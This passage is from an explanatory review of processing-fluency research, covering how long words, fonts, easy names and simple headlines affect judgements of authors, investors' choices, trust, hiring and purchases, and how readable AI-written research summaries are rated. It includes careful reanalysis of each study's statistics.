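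Repeating a study with the same names doesn't solve the problem either, because it repeats any misleading associations. Bahník lists three successful replications of Song and Schwarz's result, but two used the original names and the third used only four names. The experiments on foreign accents had the same weakness when they relied on a few speakers, and studies of easily pronounced company names could have it too. Bahník and Vranka could not fully avoid it. They could invent any number of new names but had only ten original additive names to compare them with, which made it hard to establish that the two sets differed.

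## Long words and judgements of authors and texts

Many writers choose long words on purpose. In *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, Oppenheimer (2006) asked 110 Stanford undergraduates about their essays. Eighty-six per cent admitted having used complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent, and nearly two-thirds said they looked for complex words in a thesaurus for this purpose.

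Readers might take long words as a sign of a clever author. People with large vocabularies tend to do better on intelligence tests, and in a 1999 study by Pennebaker and King, students who used more long words in class assignments also got better exam grades. But if long words make a text harder to read, readers who judge it by ease of reading should think less of its author.

### Five experiments

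Oppenheimer first took excerpts from six personal statements by applicants for graduate study in English. He made a highly complex version of each by replacing every noun, verb and adjective with its longest suitable synonym in Microsoft Word's thesaurus, and a moderately complex version by replacing every third one. Seventy-one students each read one excerpt, decided whether to admit the applicant, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The confidence rating counted as positive for an acceptance and negative for a rejection, giving a score from −7 to 7. The originals averaged 0.67, the moderately complex versions −0.17 and the highly complex versions −2.1.

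In the other experiments, students rated the author's intelligence on a seven-point scale. The second experiment used two published translations of a paragraph by Descartes, and half the students knew who had written it. The third used a sociology dissertation abstract, either in its original form or with its long words replaced by short ones. In the fourth, students read an unedited admission essay in either Times New Roman or italicized Juice ITC, which is hard to read. In the fifth, some students read an essay printed with low toner, which made the text faint and streaky.

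The table gives the average ratings, with two-sided p-values calculated from Oppenheimer's test statistics. A two-sided p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the two versions had the same effect.

| | Students analysed | Easier version | Harder version | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Longest synonyms (admission score) | 70 | 0.67 | −2.1 | 0.09 |
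| 2. Translations, with Descartes named | 39 in both groups | 6.5 | 5.6 | 0.06 for both groups |
| 2. Translations, with no author named | | 4.7 | 4.0 | |
| 3. Shortened dissertation abstract | 85 | 4.80 | 4.26 | 0.05 |
| 4. Hard font | 51 | 4.50 | 4.04 | 0.10 |
| 5. Low toner | 27 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 0.01 |

### What the statistics support

Oppenheimer reports the first two results as significant at p < .05, but on a two-sided test neither is. The first experiment compared three groups and gave F(2, 70) = 2.46, when the threshold is about 3.1. For three groups the exact p-value is easy to calculate:

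p = (1 + 2F / 70)^(−35) = (1 + 4.92 / 70)^(−35) ≈ 0.09

The second gave F(1, 39) = 3.65, when the threshold is about 4.1.

Both p-values fall below 0.05 if they are halved, as in a one-sided test. Oppenheimer says he used a one-sided test for the hard font, and he may have used one here too. Such a test makes sense only when a difference in the other direction would be of no interest. Here it would have been of interest, because Oppenheimer thought it plausible that long words would impress readers. Halving also makes no sense for the first experiment, because a comparison of three groups has no single direction.

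The first experiment gives stronger evidence when tested for a trend. If difficult writing lowers readers' opinions of its author, ratings should fall steadily from the original to the most complex version. The correlation between complexity and rating was −0.24 (two-sided p ≈ 0.04), which is reasonable but weak support. The second experiment is inconclusive on its own. Even the difference in how difficult students found the two translations was not significant on a two-sided test.

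Four results in the same direction are stronger evidence than any one of them. Converted to standard scores, and using the trend for the first experiment, they are about 2.0, 1.9, 2.0 and 1.7. The combined score is

(2.0 + 1.9 + 2.0 + 1.7) / √4 ≈ 3.8

which would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. But the four scores are suspiciously alike. Scores from independent experiments should have a standard deviation of about 1, and these have one of about 0.15. The chance of four scores bunching that closely is roughly 1 in 200. Bunching near the threshold can arise without any intent to mislead, for instance when researchers leave out unsuccessful experiments or choose among several reasonable analyses. If something like that happened here, the combined score exaggerates the evidence. A direct replication with several hundred readers would help to settle the matter, but nobody appears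 to have published one.

Only the fifth experiment's intelligence ratings clearly pass the two-sided significance threshold, and they go in the opposite direction. Students rated the applicant as more intelligent when the essay was faintly printed, and were also more willing to admit them (2.0 against −1.8). Oppenheimer suggests that students could see the printer caused the difficulty, so they discounted it and overcorrected, as people seemed to do with famous surnames.

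That explanation fits awkwardly with the fourth experiment. Oppenheimer had printed the instructions in the hard font too, so that students would think the experimenter had chosen it, and the five he interviewed afterwards did think so. The students who read the hard font therefore also had an irrelevant cause for their difficulty, yet they gave lower ratings. Perhaps faint ink is a more obvious cause than an odd font. Oppenheimer acknowledges that nobody knew how obvious a cause had to be before people discounted it. Without a way to measure that in advance, the theory can explain either a fall or a rise in ratings. The effect of low toner was also very large (d = 1.09) for an experiment with 27 people, so it is probably an overestimate.

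### Long words or bad writing

Replacing words by rule produces odd prose. One applicant wanted to become "a more solid citizen", which the complex version changed to "I yearn to develop into a firmer substantial citizen". Another hoped to "know literature well", which became "recognize literature satisfactorily". Readers may have marked these applicants down for misusing words, regardless of how easy the words were to read.

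Oppenheimer turned to Descartes to avoid this problem, since professional translators had chosen the words. But the translation he used as the complex one has slightly shorter words than the simple one, averaging 4.3 letters against 4.6. It is hard to read because of phrases such as "There remain to be investigated by me many things". The second experiment therefore provides little evidence about long words, and Oppenheimer points out that the harder version may be the work of a less skilful translator.

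The third experiment best answers the objection. If replacing words by rule spoils a text, shorter replacements should spoil it too. Oppenheimer replaced every word of nine or more letters with its second-shortest thesaurus entry, and students rated the author of the altered text as more intelligent. So replacing words by rule does not always lower ratings.

The longest synonyms may still have done damage in the first experiment. Replacing "want" with "yearn" is a worse change than replacing "dissertation" with "thesis", as the third experiment did. Oppenheimer also used only one abstract, picked from 25 because it had the most long words, so the result may not hold for ordinary academic prose. Some changes altered the meaning. "Institutional theory" became "social theory", a much broader field. Students outside sociology probably wouldn't notice, but a sociologist might think less of the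 author.

Readers may also expect a longer word to have a more complex meaning. In experiments published in 2016, Lewis and Frank found that people matched longer words to more complex objects. A reader who sees "connotation" in place of the applicant's "meaning" may therefore find the word harder and also think the idea is more complicated.

Oppenheimer tried to show that difficulty was responsible for the effect of complexity by asking students how hard the texts were to understand. Rated difficulty statistically explained part of the effect in the first experiment, but the part it explained was not significant in the second and third. These ratings can't settle the question anyway, because misused words also make a text harder to understand.

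### Headlines

Much larger tests of simple wording come from news sites, which often show different visitors different headlines for the same story and count the clicks. *Reading dies in complexity* (Shulman, Markowitz and Rogers, 2024) analysed 7,371 of these experiments from the *Washington Post* and 22,664 from Upworthy, a site for uplifting stories. Each headline was scored on an index combining common words, Flesch Reading Ease, informal style and length.

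Within each experiment, Shulman and colleagues compared the simplest headline with the most complex. The bigger the gap in simplicity, the more clicks the simple headline tended to gain, but the correlations were tiny, at 0.055 for the *Post* and 0.022 for Upworthy. Squaring them shows that simplicity accounted for about 0.3 and 0.05 per cent of the variation. They reply that small differences add up on a large site. If 70 million visitors a month each read three stories, an extra tenth of a percentage point means more than 200,000 additional readers.

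The sites randomized which headline each visitor saw, but not how simple the headlines were. An editor who writes a plainer headline may also make it more intriguing. Shulman and colleagues adjusted for topic, which helps but can't remove every such difference.

The Upworthy result also depends on the analysis. *Linguistic effects on news headline success* (Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues, 2023), an earlier registered report on the same archive, compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and found no significant link between Flesch Reading Ease and clicks. In its model, the easier of two otherwise similar headlines would win about 50.5 per cent of the time. Longer headlines did slightly better than shorter ones, and words such as "I" and "my" mattered far more than readability. Its measure was narrower than the index, because it ignored word frequency and recorded only which headline was easier,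 not by how much. Even so, the *Post* gives better evidence for simple headlines than Upworthy does.

Shulman and colleagues then ran an experiment with controlled wording. They showed 524 people ten headlines and asked which story they would read. Sixty-nine per cent chose one of the target headlines over the comparison headlines when the targets were in simple language, compared with 44 per cent when the targets were complex. People who saw simple headlines were also better at recognising phrases from them a few minutes later (d = 0.55). The effect on choice was much larger than in the field, perhaps because the researchers made the two versions differ more than editors' drafts usually do.

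Professional writers did not share the preference. The researchers repeated the experiment with 249 people who had signed up for a webinar on effective writing, about half of them current or former journalists. Simplicity made no significant difference to which headlines they chose or remembered. The sample was large enough to rule out an effect on memory as big as the one among general readers. The writers remembered the headlines better overall than general readers did, so they may have read everything carefully, either from habit or because they wanted to do well on a test of their craft. When they tried to pick the winner in six pairs of *Post* headlines, they got an average of 3.09 right, compared with the 3 expected from guessing.

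Simple wording can therefore attract attention, at least from casual readers. But someone may click on the easier headline because they expect less work, without thinking its author any cleverer or more honest.

### Research summaries simplified by AI

In *From Complexity to Clarity*, Markowitz (2024) tested judgements of authors more directly. The journal *PNAS* asks scientists to add a plain summary, called a significance statement, to each paper. Across 34,584 papers, these statements were only slightly simpler than the technical abstracts. The statements' average Flesch score was about 13, but Flesch thought plain English should score at least 60. Markowitz also had the language model GPT-4 write statements from a sample of 800 abstracts, using the journal's instructions. GPT-4's statements were noticeably simpler than the scientists' own (d = 0.58).

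In two experiments, people read some statements by GPT-4 and others by the scientists, and rated whoever had written them. The first used five pairs of statements and 274 people, and the second used 20 pairs and 250 people. These are the average ratings on seven-point scales:

| | GPT-4, first experiment | Scientists, first experiment | GPT-4, second experiment | Scientists, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
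| Intelligent | 5.00 | 5.15 | 5.07 | 5.24 |
| Credible | 4.72 | 4.47 | 4.81 | 4.73 |
| Trustworthy | 4.70 | 4.42 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

In the first experiment, readers found authors who wrote more simply more credible and trustworthy. In the second, neither difference was significant. The most consistent result was that simpler writing made authors seem slightly less intelligent, which is the opposite of what Oppenheimer found. Readers may expect brilliant scientists to be hard to follow, and so apply a different naive theory about difficulty to them than to a student's essay. But the dissertation abstract also described research, and there simpler words seemed to help the author. Markowitz's experiments had more readers and many more texts, so they deserve more weight on this point.

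The second experiment also tested understanding. Readers of the simpler statements wrote more accurate summaries, according to GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which scored them without being told which version each person had read. GPT-4 had also written the simpler statements, so it may have given higher scores to summaries that echoed its own wording. On a multiple-choice question, roughly 65 per cent of answers were correct for the simple versions and 60 per cent for the others, but the difference was not significant (p = .11). The evidence for better understanding therefore comes mostly from the summaries, and people may find a plain text easier to paraphrase without understanding the research much better.

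Markowitz also chose the pairs in which the two versions differed most in their use of common words, so typical pairs would probably show smaller effects. GPT-4's versions may have differed from the scientists' in content as well as wording. These are early results from one journal and one family of models.

Later work has given mixed results. In *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026), 50 people without medical training read three expert-written summaries of medical reviews, then three that GPT-5.2 had written for them personally. They understood the personalised summaries better and rated them more highly. But before reading each personalised summary, they had asked a chatbot at least three questions about the research, which may have taught them some of the answers. They always read the expert versions first, so practice could also have contributed. The experiment is better evidence that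 answering readers' questions helps than that simple wording does.

Chan and colleagues also describe a less favourable result from a 2025 study by Guo and colleagues. People rated plain summaries by humans and by language models similarly, but understood the human ones better.

Language models don't automatically write simple text. *Not too long do read* (2025) used seven readability formulas to compare very short summaries of research papers. The language models' summaries scored as harder to read than both the human summaries and the original abstracts. The formulas are unreliable for such short texts, but GPT-4's statements for *PNAS* clearly don't represent all AI summaries.

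### Detailed writing and replicable research

If simple prose were a good sign of sound research, readers could reasonably trust it more. *The Language of (Non)Replicable Social Science* (Herzenstein, Rosario and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on whether it is. The team collected 299 psychology and economics studies that other researchers had tried to replicate, 42 per cent successfully, and looked for differences in writing between the original papers that replicated and those that didn't.

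A statistical model using each study's topic, authors, design and results could predict replication moderately well. In pairs of one study that replicated and one that didn't, it ranked the two correctly about 70 per cent of the time. Adding the studies' text raised this to 72 or 73 per cent. Herzenstein and colleagues describe the language of replicable studies as detailed, complex and confident, and the language of the others as vaguer and more positive.

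Text can be "complex" in this sense without being full of long words. The typical words of replicable studies included "each", "when", "than" and "not", which are short and common but help to state exactly what the researchers did and found. The evidence on words of six or more letters was mixed, and Herzenstein and colleagues draw no conclusion from it. Replicable studies tended to have longer sentences, but this link was weak and not significant when tested separately.

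The individual markers are uncertain, because Herzenstein and colleagues tested 62 features, and about three would reach significance by chance. A small comparison within papers gives the general pattern some support. They found six papers that each contained one study that replicated and one that didn't. Of the 26 features that differed at least moderately between the two kinds of study, 20 differed in the same direction as in the full sample. The replicable studies also had stronger statistical results, so their authors may have written in more detail because they had more to report.

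These findings are compatible with advice to use short words, since a plain sentence such as "We tested each child twice" can also be exact. But they suggest that simplifying research by leaving out the numbers, comparisons and conditions is risky, because it may remove details that careful readers could use to judge whether a result is likely to hold up.

### Better understanding or unearned credit

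Simple wording could raise trust in two ways. It might help people understand a good argument, in which case the extra trust is deserved. Or people might give the author credit for the ease itself, whatever the argument is worth. To separate these, researchers would need sound and flawed versions of the same study, each in plain and in difficult wording. They could then calculate

better judgement = (trust in sound − trust in flawed, plain wording) − (trust in sound − trust in flawed, difficult wording)

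unearned credit = (trust in flawed, plain wording) − (trust in flawed, difficult wording)

If plain wording helps readers judge studies, it should widen the gap between how much they trust sound and flawed ones. If it makes studies seem more credible than they are, readers should trust the flawed ones more.

Neither Oppenheimer nor Markowitz ran this test. Oppenheimer came closest in his first experiment, which used six essays of varying quality. Complexity seemed to lower ratings of good and bad essays alike, which would fit a simple penalty for difficulty. But each version of each essay had only about four readers, so the experiment could hardly have detected a difference in the penalty.

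Other evidence suggests that the undeserved credit is small. In Markowitz's second experiment, readers of the simpler statements wrote better summaries but did not trust the authors significantly more. The University of Marburg's *New article on the syntactic complexity of truth judgements* (2024) describes three online experiments that presented trivia statements in simple or complex sentences. In the first two, people took longer over the complex statements but believed them just as much, although repetition increased belief as usual. In the third, which used improved statements of equal length, people believed the simple ones slightly more.

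A more likely danger is that readers overestimate how much they have understood. *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026) reports that scientifically trained readers from other fields preferred AI-simplified summaries for understanding in 73 of 92 judgements. These readers gave opinions about their understanding but were not tested on it, and Guo and colleagues' results show that opinions and test results can differ. Simplified text may also contain errors that its readers can't see. *FactPICO* (2024) compared medical summaries by three early language models. Those by GPT-4 and Llama-2 were simpler but contained more invented information than those by Alpaca, a weaker model that stayed closer to the original.

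Plain wording can lose information even when nothing in it is false. In the 2026 corpus, the model sometimes replaced technical terms such as "NP-hard" with everyday paraphrases. "Very difficult" is easier to read, but "NP-hard" means that a problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. A reader who sees only the paraphrase may feel they understand the result without knowing that it included this comparison.

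## Ease in choices that carry consequences

Most of the experiments so far asked people for ratings, and nobody lost money by misjudging an author or a food additive. People have more reason to look past an easy name or a clear font when a mistake is expensive. But many expensive decisions involve things people know little about, which is when ease seems to have the most influence.

### Company names and share prices

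When a company first sells shares to the public, many investors know little about it beyond its name. In 2006 Adam Alter and Oppenheimer tested whether companies with easily pronounced names do better at this stage. They first had students rate the names of invented companies. The students rated names such as Hillard and Baring as easy to pronounce, and names such as Xagibdan and Creaumy as hard. Peplow (2006) reports in *Simple sounds make for sound investments* that other students, who saw only the names, expected the easily pronounced companies to do better.

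Alter and Oppenheimer then had students rate the names of 89 companies that had traded on the New York Stock Exchange between 1990 and 2004, and followed their shares from the first day of trading. In a third study, they compared shares with pronounceable ticker codes, such as KAR, with shares whose codes can't be pronounced as a word, such as RDO. The table shows how much more an investor would have made by putting $1,000 into the easier group. The figures come from Princeton University's *Study* (2006), Peplow, and Jarrett's *Why you should invest in shares with simple names* (2006).

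| | After one day | After one year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten easiest names against ten hardest | $112 | $333 |
| Pronounceable tickers against unpronounceable ones | $85 | $20 |

The $333 is the least trustworthy of these figures. According to Trouwborst (2018), in *The Fluency Effect*, a master's thesis, the differences were statistically significant after a day and a week for names, and only after a day for tickers. With ten companies in each group, chance can easily produce a large gap over a year. Suppose the one-year returns on new shares have a standard deviation of 60 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between the groups is then

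√(60² / 10 + 60² / 10) ≈ 27 percentage points

and the $333 gap is only 33 points.

If an easy name pushes a share above what the company is worth, the price should fall back as investors learn more, and anyone who bought at the end of the first day would lose money. The ticker figures fit this pattern, but the gap between easy and hard names grew. Neither one-year figure is reliable enough to show whether buyers overpaid. Oppenheimer advised investors not to change their portfolios because of the findings.

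Alter and Oppenheimer checked that company size, industry and country of origin did not explain the results for names. Another possible explanation is that better managers choose better names. Tickers would help to rule this out if companies had no say in them. Peplow describes them as codes the companies had not chosen, but companies can request a particular one. Head, Smith and Wilson suggested in 2009 that a clever ticker might be a sign of able managers. They found that shares with pronounceable tickers that hinted at the company's business beat the market by 11.5 per cent a year between 1984 and 2005. The effect of a first impression would probably have faded over that time, so ease is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

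### Do easy names cost investors money?

Green and Jame (2013), in *Company name fluency, investor recognition, and firm value*, looked beyond newly listed companies. They scored company names from 1 to 5, with higher scores for names that were short, had common letter sequences and passed a spell-check. Companies with easier names had more shareholders, and their shares traded more often. Each extra point was associated with a 2.53 per cent higher market-to-book ratio, which compares a company's stock market value with its value in its own accounts. For the median company, that is about $3.75 million in market value.

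Companies that switched to easier names also tended to gain shareholders and value. Permanent differences between companies can't explain these gains, but changes in the business might, because a company often changes its name at the same time.

Green and Jame's result for closed-end funds comes closer to showing that favouring easy names costs investors money. A closed-end fund owns a portfolio of investments, and its shares often trade at a discount to the portfolio's value. Funds with easy names traded at smaller discounts, so their buyers paid more for each dollar of investments. Those buyers may still have had good reasons to pay more, such as lower fees or a better manager.

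*Company name fluency and stock returns* reports that, among ordinary companies, those with easy names were more profitable and their shares earned higher returns, after allowing for risk. If investors had overpaid for shares because the companies' names were easy, later returns should have been lower. The paper concludes that names carry real information about companies and that some investors neglect it. The effects were concentrated among small companies and those whose share prices are sensitive to investors' moods.

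Such results can easily mislead, as Trouwborst's own analysis shows. It covers companies that belonged to the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, at some point between 1970 and 2017. Those with the easiest names beat the wider market by 0.39 per cent a month. But buying their shares and selling shares in the companies with the hardest names made no significant profit, so the companies with hard names must have done nearly as well.

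The choice of companies probably explains this. An index of about 500 companies over 576 months provides at most about 288,000 monthly returns, but Trouwborst used 402,365. Many of these returns must come from months when a company was not in the index, including years before it had grown large enough to join. Companies picked for their later success will beat the market regardless of their names. The comparison between companies with easy and hard names avoids this problem, and it showed no reliable difference.

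### When forecasters have more than a name

Share prices don't reveal why anyone bought. Fenneman, Janssen and colleagues (2023), in *Nomen est omen?*, therefore went back to the invented companies, with 653 business and economics students in one experiment and 528 in another. The original experiment had only 29 participants, and its instructions said that the study was about predicting success from names alone, which may have hinted at the expected answer. The Dutch team repeated those instructions for one group and changed them for the others. These are the average returns that students forecast for the next year, in per cent:

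| | Easy names | Hard names | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Original instructions | 5.3 | −3.1 | 8.5 |
| Neutral instructions | 5.5 | −3.9 | 9.4 |
| Told that names were random | 6.3 | −3.2 | 9.5 |
| Also saw a price chart | 3.9 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
| Neutral instructions | 5.8 | −6.5 | 12.3 |
| Told that easy names go with better performance | 14.9 | −13.1 | 28.0 |
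| Told that names were random and unrelated to performance | 6.5 | −5.5 | 11.9 |
| Also saw a random company number | 4.3 | −0.3 | 4.6 |
| Also saw earnings per share | 12.4 | 11.3 | 1.1 |

The effect of names is large and easy to reproduce when students have no other information. It didn't shrink when the researchers said the names were random. Fenneman and colleagues conclude that people like easy names without thinking about it, and also hold a belief about what such names signify. The researchers could strengthen this belief by telling students it was true.

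Another explanation for the first part is that the students may have used the names only because they needed some way to vary their answers. They had to make 30 forecasts from 30 names, and entering the same number every time would have felt uncooperative. Adding a meaningless company number cut the difference by more than half. Fenneman and colleagues think the number drew attention away from the names, but it may also have given students something else to base their answers on.

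The price chart removed the effect almost completely, and the result is precise enough to rule out a difference of much more than one percentage point. The researchers had also assigned the charts at random, so the students had replaced one uninformative cue with another, and their forecasts were not necessarily any more accurate. The students had no money at stake. Both experiments also used the 2006 names, so the results may depend partly on associations with those names.

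Real investors can look up a price chart in seconds, so if easy names still attract them, the effect may occur before they check the chart. Nobody can study thousands of shares, and Fenneman and colleagues suggest that investors may be more likely to consider companies whose names catch their attention. That would explain why companies with easy names have more shareholders even if ease doesn't affect what people expect a share to earn.

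### Readable company reports

*Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, describes a study by Miller in which small investors traded more when companies' financial reports were easier to read. The easier prose may have encouraged them to trade. But a company with bad news has a motive to write obscurely, and a complicated business may be hard to describe simply. Small investors might avoid both kinds of company for reasons unrelated to the prose.

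Comparing a company's reports from different years would help with the second problem, because its business usually stays much the same. It wouldn't help with the first, because the news changes from year to year along with the prose.

An experiment can keep the news constant. Rennekamp took disclosures from a real company and wrote more and less readable versions by changing the sentence length, vocabulary and grammar. Participants then estimated what the company's shares were worth and rated its managers. There are two simple ways in which ease might affect such a judgement:

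ease as a bonus: judgement = a × news + b × ease

ease as an amplifier: judgement = (a + c × ease) × news

Readable prose might make people respond more favourably to any news, which would soften bad news, or it might strengthen their reactions to both good and bad news. Rennekamp's participants reacted more positively to good news and more negatively to bad news when they read the more readable version, which supports the second explanation.

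The simplest explanation for that result is that readers understood the news better, which is reassuring. They may instead have overreacted, but the experiment can't settle this without a correct share value to compare their estimates with. Participants were also more likely to feel that they could trust the readable report. This trust looks more like a side effect of readability, and a dishonest company could exploit it.

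### Names of sellers and job candidates

People's names can also influence decisions about money. In a trust game, one player decides how much money to hand to a partner, who can then return some of it. Zürn and Topolinski found in 2017 that players handed more to partners with easily pronounced names, including when the researchers had assigned the names. An assigned name can't predict whether a partner will repay, so players who relied on it were using a worthless cue, though they would lose money only if it led them to trust the wrong people.

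In *Make It Short and Easy*, Silva and colleagues report that people also trusted eBay sellers more when their usernames were easy to pronounce, even when shown information about the sellers' reputations. In *Mood and fluency*, Löffler, Naber and colleagues (2024) again found that easy names increased liking and trust, in six experiments with 1,183 people. Putting people in a good or bad mood made no difference.

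Surprisingly, better information removed the effect on share forecasts but not the effect on trust. This may be because sellers usually choose their own usernames. A buyer might reasonably suspect that someone whose username is a jumble of letters is careless or using a throwaway account. The name would then be somewhat relevant to trust, and buyers would have less reason to ignore it once they saw the seller's ratings.

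Silva and colleagues told some participants that the names varied in how easy they were to pronounce and asked them to disregard this, but these participants relied on the names as much as the other participants did. People may find it harder to discount ease that comes from the name of the person being judged than ease that comes from something separate, such as background music.

*Make It Short and Easy* cites research in which people with easily pronounced names seemed to hold higher positions in companies. With job candidates, the main difficulty is telling whether an employer who prefers such names is responding to their ease or is prejudiced against the ethnic groups whose names seem hard to pronounce.

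In 2024 Ge and Wu studied more than 1,500 candidates for academic jobs in economics and found that those whose names took longer to pronounce were less likely to get an academic post. Ge and Wu also reanalysed two earlier experiments in which researchers had sent employers fictitious CVs, and found that applicants with harder-to-pronounce names received fewer replies. Because the researchers had assigned the names to the CVs, a hard name couldn't be a sign of a weaker applicant.

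A name that is hard to pronounce can also be a sign of ethnicity, so the most useful comparison is between applicants from the same group. Nowak and Szczepański are both Polish surnames, but most American employers would find Nowak much easier to say. If they call applicants named Nowak more often, a general prejudice against Poles can't be the reason. The comparison still isn't perfect, because an employer might assume that someone with the more obviously foreign name arrived more recently or speaks worse English.

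Results also depend on how researchers classify names. In 2015, Kumar, Niessen-Ruenzi and Spalt reported that investors put less money into funds whose managers had foreign-sounding names. Adams (2025) reproduced this result with their data, but not with an independently constructed sample, other ways of classifying names, or methods less sensitive to extreme values. The 2015 study concerned foreignness rather than ease, but studies of ease have to make similar choices about names.

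When fluency biases a hiring decision, the candidate is usually the one harmed. The employer loses only if the rejected candidate would have done the job better, and showing that would require evidence of how candidates perform once hired.

### Hard print and everyday choices

A font can affect a decision without making the options seem better or worse. In 2008 Song and Schwarz gave students instructions for an exercise routine. Students given a clear font expected the routine to take about 8 minutes, while those given a hard-to-read font expected about 15 and were less willing to take it up. The second group seems to have mistaken the effort of reading for the effort of exercising. Only 20 students took part, so the true difference may be much smaller. Still, the error could do harm if it put people off something that would be good for them.

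People may also mistake the effort of reading for difficulty in choosing. In a 2007 study by Novemsky and colleagues, people read product descriptions in a font that was either easy or hard to read. With the hard font, more of them put off the decision or chose a compromise, an option that falls between two others. The effect disappeared when the researchers pointed out that the font was hard to read. The study doesn't show that these people were worse off, because putting off a purchase is often harmless and can be wise.

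Mohsenin and Munz (2025), in *Disfluency Increases Reliance on Heuristic Cues in Consumer Choice*, designed their six preregistered experiments so that one choice was worse. Participants chose between two products. One had better features, while the other had only a simple point in its favour, such as a well-known brand or a recommendation. The table shows how many people chose the product with the worse features. The last column converts the percentages to an approximate d, using

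d ≈ (√3 / π) × ln(odds with hard reading / odds with easy reading)

| Product | Source of difficulty | Easy to read | Hard to read | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blender | Font | 24.2% | 35.1% | 0.29 |
| Coffee grinder | Font | 54.2% | 64.4% | 0.23 |
| Kitchen appliance | Font | 18.0% | 34.5% | 0.48 |
| Blender | Background image | 34.9% | 60.6% | 0.58 |
| Steam iron | Background image on the packaging | 30.3% | 42.7% | 0.30 |
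| Toaster | Font | 19.9% | 40.4% | 0.55 |

The coffee-grinder experiment comes closest to a real purchase, because participants entered a lottery to win whichever grinder they chose. It was also the largest, with 1,807 people. The hard font led about one person in ten to choose the grinder with the better-known brand and the worse features. This was the smallest effect of the six, which may mean that people are more careful when they might receive what they choose.

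Some participants may have relied on the brand because they had taken in less of the other information. In the first experiment, 250 people in the easy-font group recalled all the features correctly, compared with 210 in the hard-font group. The font still made a difference among these people, so missing information is unlikely to be the full explanation. But because the font affected who recalled everything, this comparison is less reliable than the main result.

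The third experiment gives better evidence that people misinterpret the difficulty of reading. Mohsenin and Munz warned some participants that the font would make the text harder to read. The warning reduced the share who chose the worse product from 34.5 to 24.5 per cent, although the text was just as hard to read. The warning may also have prompted people to read more carefully, which would have had the same effect.

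In the last experiment, some participants had to say which toaster had better features instead of which they would buy. The font made a smaller difference to their answers than it did to buying choices: 15.9 per cent picked the worse toaster when the font was hard to read, and 9.9 per cent when it was easy. The difference was not statistically significant, but it was in the same direction, so the hard font may also have led a few people to misjudge which toaster was better.

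Shoppers may do well to rely on a familiar brand if it is a fair guide to reliability, which a list of features doesn't cover. But a shopper who chose the brand only because the print was hard to read, and would have chosen the better features on a clear label, was swayed by a detail irrelevant to the products.

### The average marketing experiment

*Robustness of Fluency Effects in Marketing Research* (Kehl and Landwehr, 2023), a preliminary meta-analysis of 159 effects from marketing experiments, found an average effect of g = 0.61 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.48 to 0.73). That is larger than the corrected average for the effect of repetition on judged truth, although the repetition effect has been much easier to reproduce than most effects of ease.

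The average also conceals a lot of variation. Kehl and Landwehr attribute 84.3 per cent of the variance in the results to real differences between studies. The width of the interval implies a standard error of about 0.064. If the 159 results had roughly equal weight, the standard deviation of the true effects was about

0.064 × √159 × √0.843 ≈ 0.74

On that estimate, and assuming a normal distribution, ease would not help or would do harm in about a fifth of the situations studied. The largest effects, averaging 1.28, involved "fit", where the ease comes from things that go well together. A good match can also make an advertisement more persuasive or relevant, so these effects may not be due to ease alone.

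Kehl and Landwehr don't mention a test for publication bias in their short report, and correcting for that bias could lower their average considerably. In research on ease of recall, Weingarten and Hutchinson's corrections reduced the average d from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. The same proportional reduction would leave the marketing average between about 0.25 and 0.5. This is only a guess, since the bias may be larger or smaller in marketing, but Mohsenin and Munz found similar effects in their preregistered experiments. All six were below 0.61, and the one with a prize at stake was 0.23. A company will probably get less than the average effect from a clearer label or an easier name.

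### Rating machine-written text

Language models write smoothly even when they are wrong, so ease of reading may be a poor guide to the quality of their answers. This matters when researchers ask people to rate the answers and then use the ratings to decide whether a model can do a professional's work. Elangovan, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* that raters can confuse smooth wording with accuracy. They sampled 19 papers from leading medical journals and found that nine measured factual correctness and completeness with Likert scales, on which raters score their overall impression, for example from 1 to 5.

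The argument is plausible, but Elangovan and colleagues did not measure how much smooth wording raised the ratings in those nine papers. They rely on psychological research about other judgements, including Reber and Schwarz's study of print colour, whose effect was tiny and has been hard to reproduce. Markowitz's results on the credibility of GPT-4's simpler summaries were also mixed. A direct test would have raters judge smooth and awkward versions of answers that contain the same facts and errors. If the effect is real, the harm falls on people other than the raters, such as a patient who follows a well-written answer that gives the wrong dose.

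Elangovan and colleagues recommend splitting an answer into single facts and checking each one. For example, "Take 5 milligrams twice a day with food" contains a dose, a frequency and an instruction about meals. Someone who rates the whole sentence may give it 4 out of 5 because it sounds like something a doctor would say, but someone who has to look up the dose will notice if the correct dose is 0.5 milligrams.

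Adding more raters would not have the same benefit. Elangovan and colleagues cite a study of recommendation systems in which 65 per cent of users changed their rating when asked to rate the same item again soon afterwards. Averaging many ratings reduces such random variation, but if most raters are too generous to smooth wording, the average will be too.

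## Whether harder reading makes people think better

If easy reading makes people accept claims carelessly, harder reading might make them more careful. Someone who trusts a wrong answer because it reads smoothly might catch the error if the answer were in a hard-to-read font. In 2007, Adam Alter and colleagues argued that a feeling of difficulty works as an alarm, leading people to distrust their first impression and reason more analytically.

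The proposal requires three things to happen:

1. People feel that the material is difficult.
2. The feeling leads them to analyse the problem instead of giving the first answer that comes to mind.
3. The analysis gives them a better answer.

Hard-to-read print can fail to improve thinking in several ways. People may blame the difficulty on poor printing. They may think for longer but use the time to justify a wrong answer. Or they may realise that their first answer is wrong without being able to find the right one.

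### Forty students and three problems

Alter and colleagues' best-known experiment used the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three short maths problems that Shane Frederick published in 2005. Each problem has a tempting wrong answer. In one, five machines take five minutes to make five widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets. Many people answer 100 minutes, though the arithmetic is easy once they doubt that answer. Each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so 100 machines make 100 widgets in five minutes.

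Forty Princeton students took the test, half in clear black print and half in small, pale grey italics. Those given the hard-to-read print solved an average of 2.45 problems, compared with 1.90 for the others (d = 0.71). Malcolm Gladwell and Daniel Kahneman both described the result in bestselling books.

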